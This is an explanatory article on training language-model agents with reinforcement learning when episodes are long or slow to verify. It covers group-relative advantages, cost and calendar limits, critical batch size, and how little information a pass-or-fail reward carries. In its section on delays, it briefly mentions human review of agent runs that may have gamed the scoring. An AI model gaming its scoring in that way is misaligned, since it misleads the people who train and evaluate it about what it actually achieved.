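# Reinforcement learning from long episodes that are slow to verify

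## How agents learn from finished attempts

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that scored well. In work on large language models, it complements imitation, in which a model learns to predict text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning needs a task, a model that sometimes succeeds at it, and a way to tell success from failure, whereas imitation needs examples of good work. The current wave began with o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers have since widened the range of tasks and used more computation, as Barber and Denain recount in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI.

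In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a model can answer in seconds or minutes, and a program can compare the answer with the known solution almost at once. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train agents. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a desktop with mouse and keyboard, and it may work on one task over hundreds of steps. Some attempts last hours, and others end quickly but produce work that is hard to judge. In both cases, a training run collects fewer results per day and per dollar than it would on mathematics problems.

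### The training loop

A training task has an instruction, a starting state (files, messages, open applications) and a verifier. The verifier turns a finished attempt into a number. It can be a test program, a check of the computer's state, a second model acting as judge, a person, or a later event in the world. An episode is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the final state that the verifier scores. Many papers call this a "rollout."

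Within an episode, the model alternates between actions and observations. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent must use the payment app Venmo to pay two friends, Alice and Bob, what the user owes them for a trip. The friends have texted the amounts. The agent's first action is a few lines of code that search the phone's messages for Alice's name and a dollar sign. The observation is a list of messages, one of which asks for a third of a $330 hotel bill. The agent works out $110, finds the sender's account by her phone number, makes the payment and reads the confirmation. It then looks for Bob's message, pays him and declares the task finished.

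Chen and colleagues trained their agent on tasks of this kind in AppWorld, a benchmark of nine simulated consumer apps. AppWorld's verifier is a set of unit tests, small programs that each check one fact. They check whether the agent made the right changes, whether it changed anything else by accident, and whether its answer is correct if the task asks for one. The reward is the fraction of tests that pass.

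That fraction is an outcome reward, which the agent receives once, for the result of the whole episode. An outcome reward can still be finely graded. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators, scores the final state of the computer against about 27 checkpoints per task, regardless of the order in which the agent reached them. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, compared a graded score for finished travel plans with a plain pass or fail. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, had a slightly higher success rate after training on the graded score (62.8 percent) than after training on pass or fail (60.9 percent).

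A step reward scores part of an episode before the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a version for mathematical reasoning. A separate model scores each step of a solution, and each token (a word or piece of a word) receives credit for the scores of its own step and all later steps.

Engineers call the model that chooses actions the "policy", and a policy update is one change to its weights, computed from a batch of scored episodes. The current model attempts a batch of tasks, several times each. The verifier scores the episodes, the training program computes an update from the scores, and the updated model makes the next round of attempts. Chen and colleagues ran six attempts per task on 72 tasks, with a limit of 40 interactions per attempt. During training, their model's completion rate on ordinary test tasks rose from 39.2 to 71.3 percent.

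### One update, worked through

A raw reward does not tell the training program what to do with an episode. Passing half the tests may be a fine result on a hard task and a poor one on an easy task. A common solution is to compare attempts at the same task with one another. *DeepSeekMath* introduced the best-known version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives each episode a group-relative advantage:

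advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out the case of a pass-or-fail verifier, which gives each success a reward of 1 and each failure 0. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at one task and 4 succeed. The average reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The 16 advantages sum to zero.

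The training program now adjusts the weights so that the tokens the model produced in the successful episodes become more probable in their context and those from the failed ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage. It skips the observations, since those came from the environment. To limit the size of each change, the program compares a token's new probability with its probability when the model generated the episode. Once the ratio of the two has moved past a set limit in the desired direction, the token stops contributing to the update.

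Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing by 15 instead of 16, which gives +1.68 and −0.56; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with group size and the diversity of rewards, among the things that affect the estimate. The number of successes matters far more:

| Successes in 16 attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
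| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

When all attempts in a group fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Developers therefore choose tasks of moderate difficulty. The people Barber and Denain interviewed, at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks, wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Small groups are risky at such rates. If a model succeeds 2 percent of the time, all the attempts in a group of 16 will fail in about 72 percent of cases, wasting the computation used to run them.

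Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the division favours questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because their small standard deviations produce large advantages. Chen and colleagues left it out and compared each attempt with the average of the others, so a success in the example above would score 1 − 3/15 = +0.80 and a failure 0 − 4/15 = −0.27. When they put the division back, their agent's success rate fell from 71.3 to 61.9 percent. They suspect that it drew weight away from tasks that the agent could sometimes solve. This result is for one model on one benchmark, and GRPO with the division is still widely used.

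With an outcome reward, every token of an episode receives the same advantage. In *DeepSeekMath*, an episode was a single written solution of at most 1,024 tokens. Claude Opus 4.7, at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 318 tool calls per *OSWorld 2.0* task. If such a long episode succeeds, training reinforces a wrong click that the agent later undid as much as the decision that solved the task. If it fails, training discourages the sound decisions as much as the one that caused the failure.

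### Three delays

People use "slow to verify" for three different delays, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

An agent may have to act for hours before there is anything to score. For example, an agent might have to build a prediction model for a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. It writes code, trains a model, checks the accuracy, changes the code and trains again. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run of such code averaged nearly 200 seconds, whereas the unit tests of ordinary software tasks finish in seconds. Earlier projects had allowed an agent up to 24 hours for one task. The paper counts the long code runs as part of verification, but the agent needs their output to choose its next action, so they lengthen the episode itself. The scoring that follows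 only compares the agent's predictions with hidden answers. The writer Dwarkesh Patel discussed this delay before scoring in 2025, when he argued that computer use would be slow to improve.

In other tasks, the agent finishes quickly but checking its work is slow or expensive. An agent might write a forty-page legal memorandum in ten minutes, and a lawyer might then need a day to find out whether it is sound. Even tasks with automatic scoring can need human review. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the evaluation procedure at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models. About 1,000 agent runs should in theory take a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because infrastructure failures force runs to restart and partly because several people review runs in which the agent may have gamed the scoring. METR does this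 to evaluate models, but a training run that relied on the same kind of review would also have to wait for it.

The remaining delay is the wait for the outcome itself, which a faster agent or checker would not shorten. Suppose an agent sets the price of an annual subscription. It may finish in five minutes, and counting the renewals is easy, but they happen a year later. The developer can wait for them or train on an earlier signal, such as the number of new subscribers in the first week, though that signal may not predict renewals.

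### Three measures of length

Descriptions of "long" tasks mix up three quantities: how much clock time the agent takes, how many tokens or actions it produces, and how long a skilled person would need for the same task.

METR's time horizon belongs to the last of these. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it relies on estimates. METR (2026) warns that the figure is not how long an AI can work on its own. A model with a two-hour time horizon does not need two hours for a two-hour task, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete. This is largely because agents take fewer actions, as they often write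 a program in one go and have less to look up.

In mid-2025, *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) described desktop agents that needed tens of minutes for tasks people do in a few, mostly because the agents made many calls to large models for planning and reflection. Recent frontier models are faster. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on identical virtual machines and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, averaged 90 seconds on a selection of tasks from the original OSWorld, where the median human time is about two minutes. At its high setting, the same model averaged 914 seconds (about 15 minutes) on a selection from *OSWorld 2.0*, while the median human time for the full benchmark is about 1.6 hours. That is roughly a sixth of the human time, but the comparison is only an indication because the two figures cover different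 sets of tasks and one is a mean and the other a median.

Smaller models are still slower than people on very short tasks. On *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests models on single interface elements, the fastest configuration took 3.7 times as long as a person and the slowest took 21.5 times as long. The slowest averaged 72 seconds per successful task, which implies that the person took a little over three seconds.

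Tokens, actions and clock time can also come apart within a single model. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on the same 50 OSWorld tasks at different reasoning settings:

| Average per task | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 1,598 | 4,125 |
| Steps | 56.0 | 32.5 |
| Clock time | 492 s | 268 s |
| Score | 33.6% | 57.6% |

The episodes at low reasoning used less than half as many tokens but took nearly twice as many steps and seconds, because the model kept repeating actions that did not work, such as trying to fill in a spreadsheet through key combinations. Each extra step requires a screenshot, a call to the model and a wait for the application to respond. The human time for these tasks was the same in both columns.

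Clock time determines how soon a training run can make its next update, and the number of tokens determines much of its computing cost. METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, which is a measure of difficulty, so a rise in it does not by itself show how much longer episodes have become.

### Budget and calendar

Zhou and colleagues calculate the machine time for one training task by multiplying the number of attempts, the number of steps in each attempt, and the time each step takes to execute. With 16 attempts of 20 steps and 200 seconds per step, a single task uses almost 18 hours of machine time before the model learns anything from it. Running the attempts in parallel cuts the wait to about 67 minutes, but the developer still pays for the 18 hours. Barber and Denain quote an estimate from the company Mechanize that the computation for one ordinary task during reinforcement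 learning costs about $2,400.

Extra machines cannot remove the wait between updates if each round of attempts has to come from the model that the previous round produced. Suppose a run needs 1,000 updates. The waiting alone takes about ten days with 15-minute episodes and 83 days with two-hour episodes. Long episodes use more of both the training budget and the time available before the model is due.

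## Episode length against number of episodes

Two short formulas describe the limits that episode length places on a training run, one for the budget and one for the calendar.

The spending formula gives the number of episodes that the developer can afford:

episodes affordable = budget ÷ (cost of generation + cost of the environment + cost of verification)

All three costs are per episode. Generation is the computation that produces the model's tokens. The environment is whatever the agent works in, such as a virtual machine with a desktop.

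The calendar formula gives the shortest time in which a run can finish if each update waits for its own episodes:

minimum duration = number of updates × (episode time + checking time + update time)

A hypothetical run of 50 updates with 512 episodes each, for example 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks, needs 25,600 episodes. The table below leaves out checking and update time and is calculated with all 512 agents in a batch working at once. An agent-hour is one agent working for one hour.

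| Episode length | Agent-hours for the run | Minimum duration | Updates that 51,200 agent-hours buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 2,100 | about 4 hours | 1,200 |
| 2 hours | 51,200 | about 4 days | 50 |
| 12 hours | 307,200 | 25 days | about 8 |

Checking affects both formulas. Suppose a two-hour episode costs $8 to generate and run, and a test program scores it for almost nothing. The whole run then costs about $205,000. If a person paid $50 an hour needs half an hour to score each episode, the cost per episode rises to $33, and the same budget covers only about 6,200 episodes, or 12 updates. If the run kept all 50 updates, reviewing would lengthen it by 25 hours with 512 reviewers working in parallel, or by 200 hours with 64.

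### The price of one task

The $8 in this example is close to a published estimate. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, derived the $2,400 per task that Barber and Denain quote. They write for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories and so has an interest in the conclusion that laboratories should pay more for each task.

Their calculation starts from the number of tokens in an attempt. In August 2025, attempts at SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of software tasks, averaged about 20,000 tokens, and in the authors' experience the training tasks of leading laboratories already averaged about 100,000. Epoch AI had observed fivefold growth per year, so they projected 500,000 tokens within a year. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, which was what customers paid for the output of xAI's model Grok 4:

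- one attempt: 500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50
- one task in one training run: 64 attempts × $7.50 = $480
- the same task used five times in research and production runs: 5 × $480 = $2,400

At 100,000 tokens, which they took as typical at the time, the last figure would be $480. They argued that a laboratory spending this much on computation for a task would waste the money if the task had cost only $100 to build and taught the model little.

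Several of these inputs are disputable. Erdil and colleagues take the figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek's R1 training run, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 16 attempts per question, which would reduce the estimate to $120 per run and $600 with five uses. Still, 64 is plausible for hard tasks, since Barber and Denain's interviewees also mentioned one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

The price per attempt matters more. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an online essay that questions whether better training tasks will speed up AI progress, estimates that the computation for a hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. In the discussion below the essay, its author judged that Mechanize's forecast of spending on the average environment was perhaps ten or more times too high. He argued that companies also train on many smaller tasks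 and do not always use large numbers of reasoning tokens. He added that the prices they charge customters can easily be three times their computing costs. Correcting for that markup alone would reduce Mechanize's $2,400 to $800.

A commenter objected that 500,000 tokens is not especially high for hard software tasks, which often take millions. The essay's author agreed that the gap between the estimates narrows considerably for the hardest tasks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a rough guess of more than a million output tokens for an episode at the limit of a model's ability. At Mechanize's price, such an episode would cost over $15.

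The dispute about markups is over what "cost" means. Erdil and colleagues use the customer price because a laboratory that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell the same computation. That price is the right measure if customers are waiting to buy the computation, but the laboratory gives up much less if the chips would otherwise be idle.

Cost can also be estimated from chip rental prices. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses an April 2026 price of $2.49 per hour for Nvidia's H100. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first model in its R1 project, for about 198 hours on 512 H800s, a similar chip. At the H100 price, that run would cost about $250,000, including the model updates. It produced 5.3 million answers, so each would cost roughly 5 cents. Those answers were mostly a few thousand tokens long and required no virtual machine. At Mechanize's figure of $7.50, an attempt costs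 about 150 times as much.

### Why more machines do not buy more updates

A batch of 512 episodes, each running on its own machine, takes about as long as the slowest episode. With only 256 machines, the developer would have to run the batch in two rounds, so adding machines shortens the run until there are 512. Any more would sit idle unless the developer adds episodes to the batch, because the next batch has to wait for the updated model.

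Nor do extra machines do much to shorten a single episode, since the agent's tokens and actions have to come one after another.

Short episodes let a developer make many updates in little time. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with 10,400 updates of 512 answers each, at an average of 69 seconds per update. If every update had waited for a new batch of two-hour episodes, the waiting alone would have taken 867 days.

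DeepSeek made its 10,400 updates with only 650 rounds of generation, about 18 minutes apart, because it generated 8,192 answers at a time and divided them among 16 updates. With two-hour episodes, 650 rounds would take 54 days. The drawback of this method is that the last update in each round trains on answers from a model that is 15 updates old. Developers can also let new episodes start while an update is still in progress, which has a similar drawback.

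The contrast is just as large at the scale of a university laboratory. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter model to summarise partial solutions to mathematics problems. On three H100s, 80 updates took 238 seconds each, a little over five hours in total. The run used 18 chip-hours, or about $45 at the rental price above. If each update had required a two-hour episode, the 80 updates would have taken almost a week.

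### Critical batch size

A developer with spare machines can make each batch larger and hope to need fewer updates. How well this works depends on how noisy the episodes are.

An update follows an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would improve the average result fastest. A single episode gives a poor estimate, since the agent may have succeeded by luck or failed because of one slip. Averaging over a batch of B episodes divides the variance of the estimate by B. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, compared the noise with the signal in a quantity called the gradient noise scale. In its simpler form, it is

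noise scale = total variance of the single-example gradients ÷ squared length of the true gradient

Suppose a model has only one weight, its true gradient is 1, and gradient estimates from single episodes have a standard deviation of 20. The noise scale is 20² ÷ 1² = 400. Averaging over 100 episodes gives a typical error of 20 ÷ √100 = 2, twice the true gradient. With 400 episodes, the error equals the true gradient. With 6,400, it is only a quarter of the true gradient, so more episodes would improve the estimate little.

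McCandlish and colleagues derived the best possible progress from one update as the maximum progress divided by (1 + noise scale ÷ B). A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half the maximum, and a batch four times as large achieves 80 percent. For a whole training run, they found that a similar relation fits well:

updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + critical batch size ÷ B)

examples needed = minimum examples × (1 + B ÷ critical batch size)

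At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. Much smaller batches need many more updates and save few examples, while much larger ones need many more examples and save few updates. The derivation assumes a well-chosen learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights. It also optimizes only the next step, which is not always best over a whole run.

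If 512 episodes is the critical batch size of the invented run, its minimum is 25 updates and 12,800 episodes. With two-hour episodes, the developer can choose among the following (rounded):

| Episodes per update | Updates | Agent-hours | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 125 | 32,000 | 10.4 days |
| 512 | 50 | 51,200 | 4.2 days |
| 2,048 | 31 | 128,000 | 2.6 days |
| 8,192 | 27 | 435,200 | 2.2 days |

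Increasing the batch size from 512 to 8,192 episodes multiplies the cost by 8.5 and saves two days. The run needs at least 25 updates at any batch size, which takes 50 hours. With 12-hour episodes, the minimum is 12.5 days.

Long tasks may have larger critical batch sizes. McCandlish and colleagues expected more noise where rewards are rare or arrive after many steps. The critical batch sizes they measured, averaged over training, ranged from 400 to 8,000 frames for Atari games and reached about 3 million for a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2. They could not measure the full five-against-five game but estimated more than 8 million. They noted that the number of updates Dota agents needed did not grow nearly as much as these figures might suggest, and that much of the extra computation for more capable models could perhaps run in parallel. If so, harder tasks would increase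 the cost of training more than the time it takes. However, a frame is only a small part of an episode, so a developer cannot use these figures to decide how many two-hour episodes to put in a batch.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), from OpenAI's later work on Dota, reports that a batch eight times as large made early training about 2.5 times as fast. If that speedup held throughout training, the agent that reached superhuman play in two months would have needed about five with the smaller batch. But with the larger batch, the agent used 3.2 times as much experience to reach the same skill. The researchers had not adjusted the learning rate for each batch size, which may have reduced the benefit.

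Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, made that adjustment for a current language model. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems until it scored at least 77 percent on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. All runs used the same hardware, and the counts cover only the answers the program kept for training.

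| Answers per update | Updates to target | Total answers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

Up to a batch size of 8,192 answers, larger batches reduced the number of updates needed, with almost no increase in the total number of answers. Beyond that size, the model needed 60 percent more answers than in the 8,192-answer run. This boundary is approximate because the researchers tested the model only at intervals, and some runs had already passed 77 percent when tested.

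If these results held for two-hour episodes, they would weaken the calendar limit considerably. Two hundred updates of 512 episodes would take almost 17 days, while 15 updates of 8,192 would take 30 hours and use 20 percent more agent-hours. The developer would need 8,192 agents working at once instead of 512. But Li and colleagues trained on single written answers rather than hours-long episodes, and the boundary differed between their experiments. In a second experiment, with a different model and training method and a wider set of problems, learning per answer held steady up to 2,048 answers per update and changed at 4,096.

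The hours in the table fell much less than the number of updates because the hardware stayed the same. An update took about 4 minutes with 512 answers and 34 minutes with 8,192. The larger batches saved time by using the chips more fully. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce another token, but one read can serve many answers in progress. In the second experiment, four times as many answers took only 1.74 times as long to collect. Long episodes limit this saving because each answer in progress also takes up memory in proportion to its length, so a chip can hold fewer of them at once.

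The advantage disappeared when Li and colleagues doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 answers without adjusting the learning rate. The model needed 67 percent more answers and took 16.9 hours instead of 11.9.

The critical batch size also changes during training. McCandlish and colleagues found that it typically grew at least tenfold over a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) doubted that gradient noise was a reliable guide to it and measured it more directly in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. They found that it began near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with small batches at first and larger ones later, and got a slightly better result than the original run with 43 percent fewer updates. In reinforcement learning with long episodes, small early batches would save agent-hours,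 but we would still have to wait the full two hours for each early update.

The critical batch size estimated from gradient noise is not a useful guide in every kind of reinforcement learning. In value-based methods, a network learns to predict future reward and the agent picks the action with the highest predicted reward. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) reports that this estimate had little correlation with the batch size that worked best for these methods.

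### Dividing a fixed number of episodes

Once the developer knows how many episodes the budget allows, there are three ways to use them: more tasks per update, more attempts at each task, or more updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this choice with about 120,000 hours of computation on H200 chips and three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote the budget as a product:

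total episodes = tasks per update × attempts per task × updates

Runs with the same product can produce very different models. Runs with few attempts per task improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with many attempts started more slowly and kept improving for longer. The best number of attempts therefore rose with the budget, up to 512 on easier mathematics problems, where trying as many as 2,048 brought no further gain. The researchers attribute much of the benefit to interference between tasks, in which an update that helps with one task can make the model worse at another. More attempts per task spread the improvement more evenly across tasks.

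Problems that the model could solve at most one time in 16 had a lower ceiling. Many attempts went to problems that the model never solved, and the average score benefited more from smaller groups and more updates. More attempts did help the model solve more of these problems at least occasionally. This creates a conflict for long agent tasks, which models often fail. The division that uses the budget best on hard problems needs many successive updates, and long episodes make each update slow. Cheng and colleagues worked with single written answers, so the ceilings themselves may not apply to agents.

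Developers can also use the budget to let each episode run longer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared mathematics training with limits of 14,000 and 32,000 tokens per answer. The longer limit slowed early progress but led to a higher final score once the run had enough computation. Larger batches had the same effect. A run with a small budget may therefore do better with short episodes, even if long ones would score higher with more computation.

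### When episodes grow during training

So far, the episodes in the invented run have all been the same length. In practice, models often learn to work for longer during training. R1-Zero's average answer grew from roughly 500 to 9,000 tokens over its first 8,000 updates, or about one token per update.

This growth makes extra updates progressively more expensive. Toby Ord argued in *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* that models gain much less from extra training computation than from extra computation during use, and an online discussion of his argument produced a simple derivation that may explain part of the difference. Suppose that episode length is proportional to the number of updates already made. The total length of all episodes up to update T is then proportional to

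1 + 2 + 3 + … + T = T(T + 1) ÷ 2

which is about T² ÷ 2 for a long run. The number of updates therefore grows only with the square root of the computation, and 100 times the computation buys 10 times the updates.

Elapsed time grows in the same way. If episodes in the invented run last 5 minutes at the first update, 10 at the second and so on, up to 250 at the fiftieth, the 50 updates take at least 106 hours. If the run continues to 500 updates, with episodes lengthening at the same rate, the last episodes take almost 42 hours each and the whole run takes 435 days, about 98 times as long for ten times the updates.

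With 100 times the computation, training can run only about 4.6 times as many updates if episode length grows with the square of the number of updates, but 100 times as many if length stays constant.

A developer can prevent the growth by limiting episode length, but this may also keep the model from improving as much. DeepSeek limited R1-Zero's answers to 32,768 tokens until update 8,200, then doubled the limit. Both answer length and performance then jumped. The derivation counts updates but doesn't account for how much the model learns from each one, so a run with fewer updates on longer episodes can still produce a better model.

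## How much a long episode teaches

A language model learns from every token it reads in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning an agent may produce a million tokens before it receives a single pass or fail. Toby Ord's 2025 essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that an hour of pre-training offers a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as much information as an hour of reinforcement learning.

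Ord measures information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail reward has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit, whether the episode lasted ten seconds or ten hours.

In pre-training, the model predicts the next token and then sees the real one. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from a token. A model that already knows how common each token is can learn about 11 bits, and one that also makes good use of the preceding text can learn about 3. Ord takes 3 bits as typical for most of pre-training. As a rough check, he divides the storage in GPT-4's weights (about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by his estimate) by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token. The weights therefore had room for that much information,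 but the model may have kept less.

For reasoning problems, Ord started from DeepSeek's R1, which used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. For agents, he started from METR's tests of OpenAI's o3, which succeeded on about half of the tasks that take people 90 minutes. METR let the model use 16 million tokens per task, including the tokens it read, and Ord guessed that the model wrote about a million of them.

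| Type of training | Tokens per signal | Maximum bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, at the start | 1 | 16 |
| Pre-training, most of the time | 1 | about 3 |
| Reasoning problems | more than 10,000 | less than 0.0001 |
| Tasks at the limit of a 2025 agent | about 1,000,000 | about 0.000001 |

By these figures, a token of text provides about 30,000 times as much information as a token of reasoning and 3 million times as much as a token in an agent's episode. Ord's published range is lower at both ends and would fit episodes of 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens if each token of text provided one bit.

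The totals for whole training runs are just as far apart. DeepSeek generated 5.3 million answers to train R1-Zero. The rewards for those answers carried at most one bit each, or two-thirds of a megabyte in total. At 3 bits per token, GPT-4's training text carried nearly four terabytes.

Ord stresses that these are upper limits and that a model may learn less from either kind of training. He also notes that a graded score can carry more than one bit. *OSWorld 2.0*, for example, has about 27 checkpoints per task. If all count equally, there are 28 possible totals, and a total carries at most log₂ 28 ≈ 4.8 bits. Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Graded scores helped the largest model only slightly in Wu and colleagues' travel-planning experiment.

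The one-bit limit applies only to the reward. An agent also reads web pages, error messages and command output, which contain information about its environment. The usual training methods do not teach the model to predict this material, so it affects the weights only indirectly, by determining the situations in which training makes the agent's actions more or less likely.

### When the agent usually fails

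A pass-or-fail reward carries a full bit only if the agent succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information is the entropy of the result:

bits per episode = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

At a success rate of 1 percent, a success carries 6.6 bits of information because it is rare, while a failure carries only 0.014 bits because it is expected. The average is 0.01 × 6.6 + 0.99 × 0.014, or about 0.08 bits per episode. A person's demonstration of an answer that the model would give 1 percent of the time carries 6.6 bits every time, which is one reason imitation works better for tasks the model can hardly do yet.

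Low success rates also mean that more groups consist entirely of failures, which are useless for group-relative training. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 16 attempts in a group fail is (1 − p)¹⁶. At a success rate of 1 percent, this is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85 percent.

| Success rate | Bits per episode | Chance that a group of 16 teaches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.003% |
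| 25% | 0.81 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 98% |

At a 1 percent success rate, a developer needs on average almost seven groups, or about 108 episodes, to get one group the model can learn from. With two-hour episodes, that takes about 215 agent-hours. Even among groups of 64 attempts, 53 percent contain no success.

At the other end of the scale, an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per episode. Ord points out that this is a problem for developers who want to raise reliability above 99 percent, and for those who try to avoid long episodes by training on short tasks that the model already does well.

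### Whether all bits are worth the same

Ord's factor compares amounts of information, not how useful the information is. Much of what a model learns in pre-training has little to do with any task, such as Ord's example of the exact wording of a hastily written comment on a discussion board. But whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author calls speculative, bases an explanation on this difference. The author at first accepted reasoning like Ord's but could not reconcile it with the results. Models often go from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly within a few hundred or thousand updates, and sometimes improve a good deal in ten. With 512 episodes per update, ten updates carry at most 5,120 bits, or 640 bytes. The author's explanation is that text prediction moves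 the weights in many directions at once, most of them irrelevant to the task, while a reward moves them only towards success.

As evidence, the author cites a form of imitation in which developers collect a model's own successful episodes and train it to predict every token in them. This works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it gives the model feedback on every token. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote those tokens itself. The only new information is which episodes succeeded, which is again at most one bit per episode. The first update of this kind of imitation even moves the weights, on average, in the same direction as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Imitation may do worse simply because it discards the failed episodes.

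Still, the basic objection is right that a factor of a million in information does not mean that reinforcement learning is a million times less useful. But this does not offset the disadvantage of longer episodes. A bit of information about success is no more valuable after a million tokens than after 10,000, and it takes 100 times as many tokens to get.

In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord separately claims that extra training computation brings low returns. He bases this claim on OpenAI's benchmark results, not on counting bits, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the data as thin.

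### What the model knows before its first episode

A few bits of information can be enough if the model needs to change only a little. A pre-trained model can already write English and code and recall a great many facts about the world. Reinforcement learning can then train it to choose well among the things it can do.

Agents that learn games from scratch show how much prior knowledge helps. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) compared such agents with people. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, a person can reach a score of about 20 after a few episodes. They extrapolated that even an infinitely wide network would need 18 million interactions to do the same, around 10,000 times as many as a person. For Dota 2, they estimated a gap of 100 to 1,000 times. They call the StarPilot comparison unfair because people can already recognise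 objects on a screen, while the network has to learn this from the game. They expected a smaller gap for pre-trained models.

Pre-training therefore largely explains why reinforcement learning works despite its meagre rewards. But according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, reinforcement learning still cannot teach a model something that requires very many bits, such as a language it has never seen. A model that almost never succeeds also gets hardly any reward to learn from. Developers respond with "mid-training", in which the model learns to predict text that resembles its future work before reinforcement learning begins. Ordinary internet text contains few examples of an agent carrying out a task, so someone has to collect or generate them. For long tasks, this shifts part of the cost from running episodes to producing data.

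Ord hypothesizes that the lack of information makes the trained system's abilities narrow. Reinforcement learning produced superhuman players of Atari games and Go, but training on one Atari game usually made DeepMind's system worse at another, and a system superhuman at Go could not play tic-tac-toe against a child. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that nobody at the laboratory had in mind, and early GPT models had abilities that surprised their makers. Ord expects fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training.

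The 2026 essay agrees that the gains are concentrated on the rewarded tasks, but argues that pre-training does not generalise far either and only appears to because its text covers so much. If so, developers could make reinforcement learning broader by adding more kinds of tasks. The cost of long episodes would then limit how many kinds they could add.

### Credit for a hundred decisions

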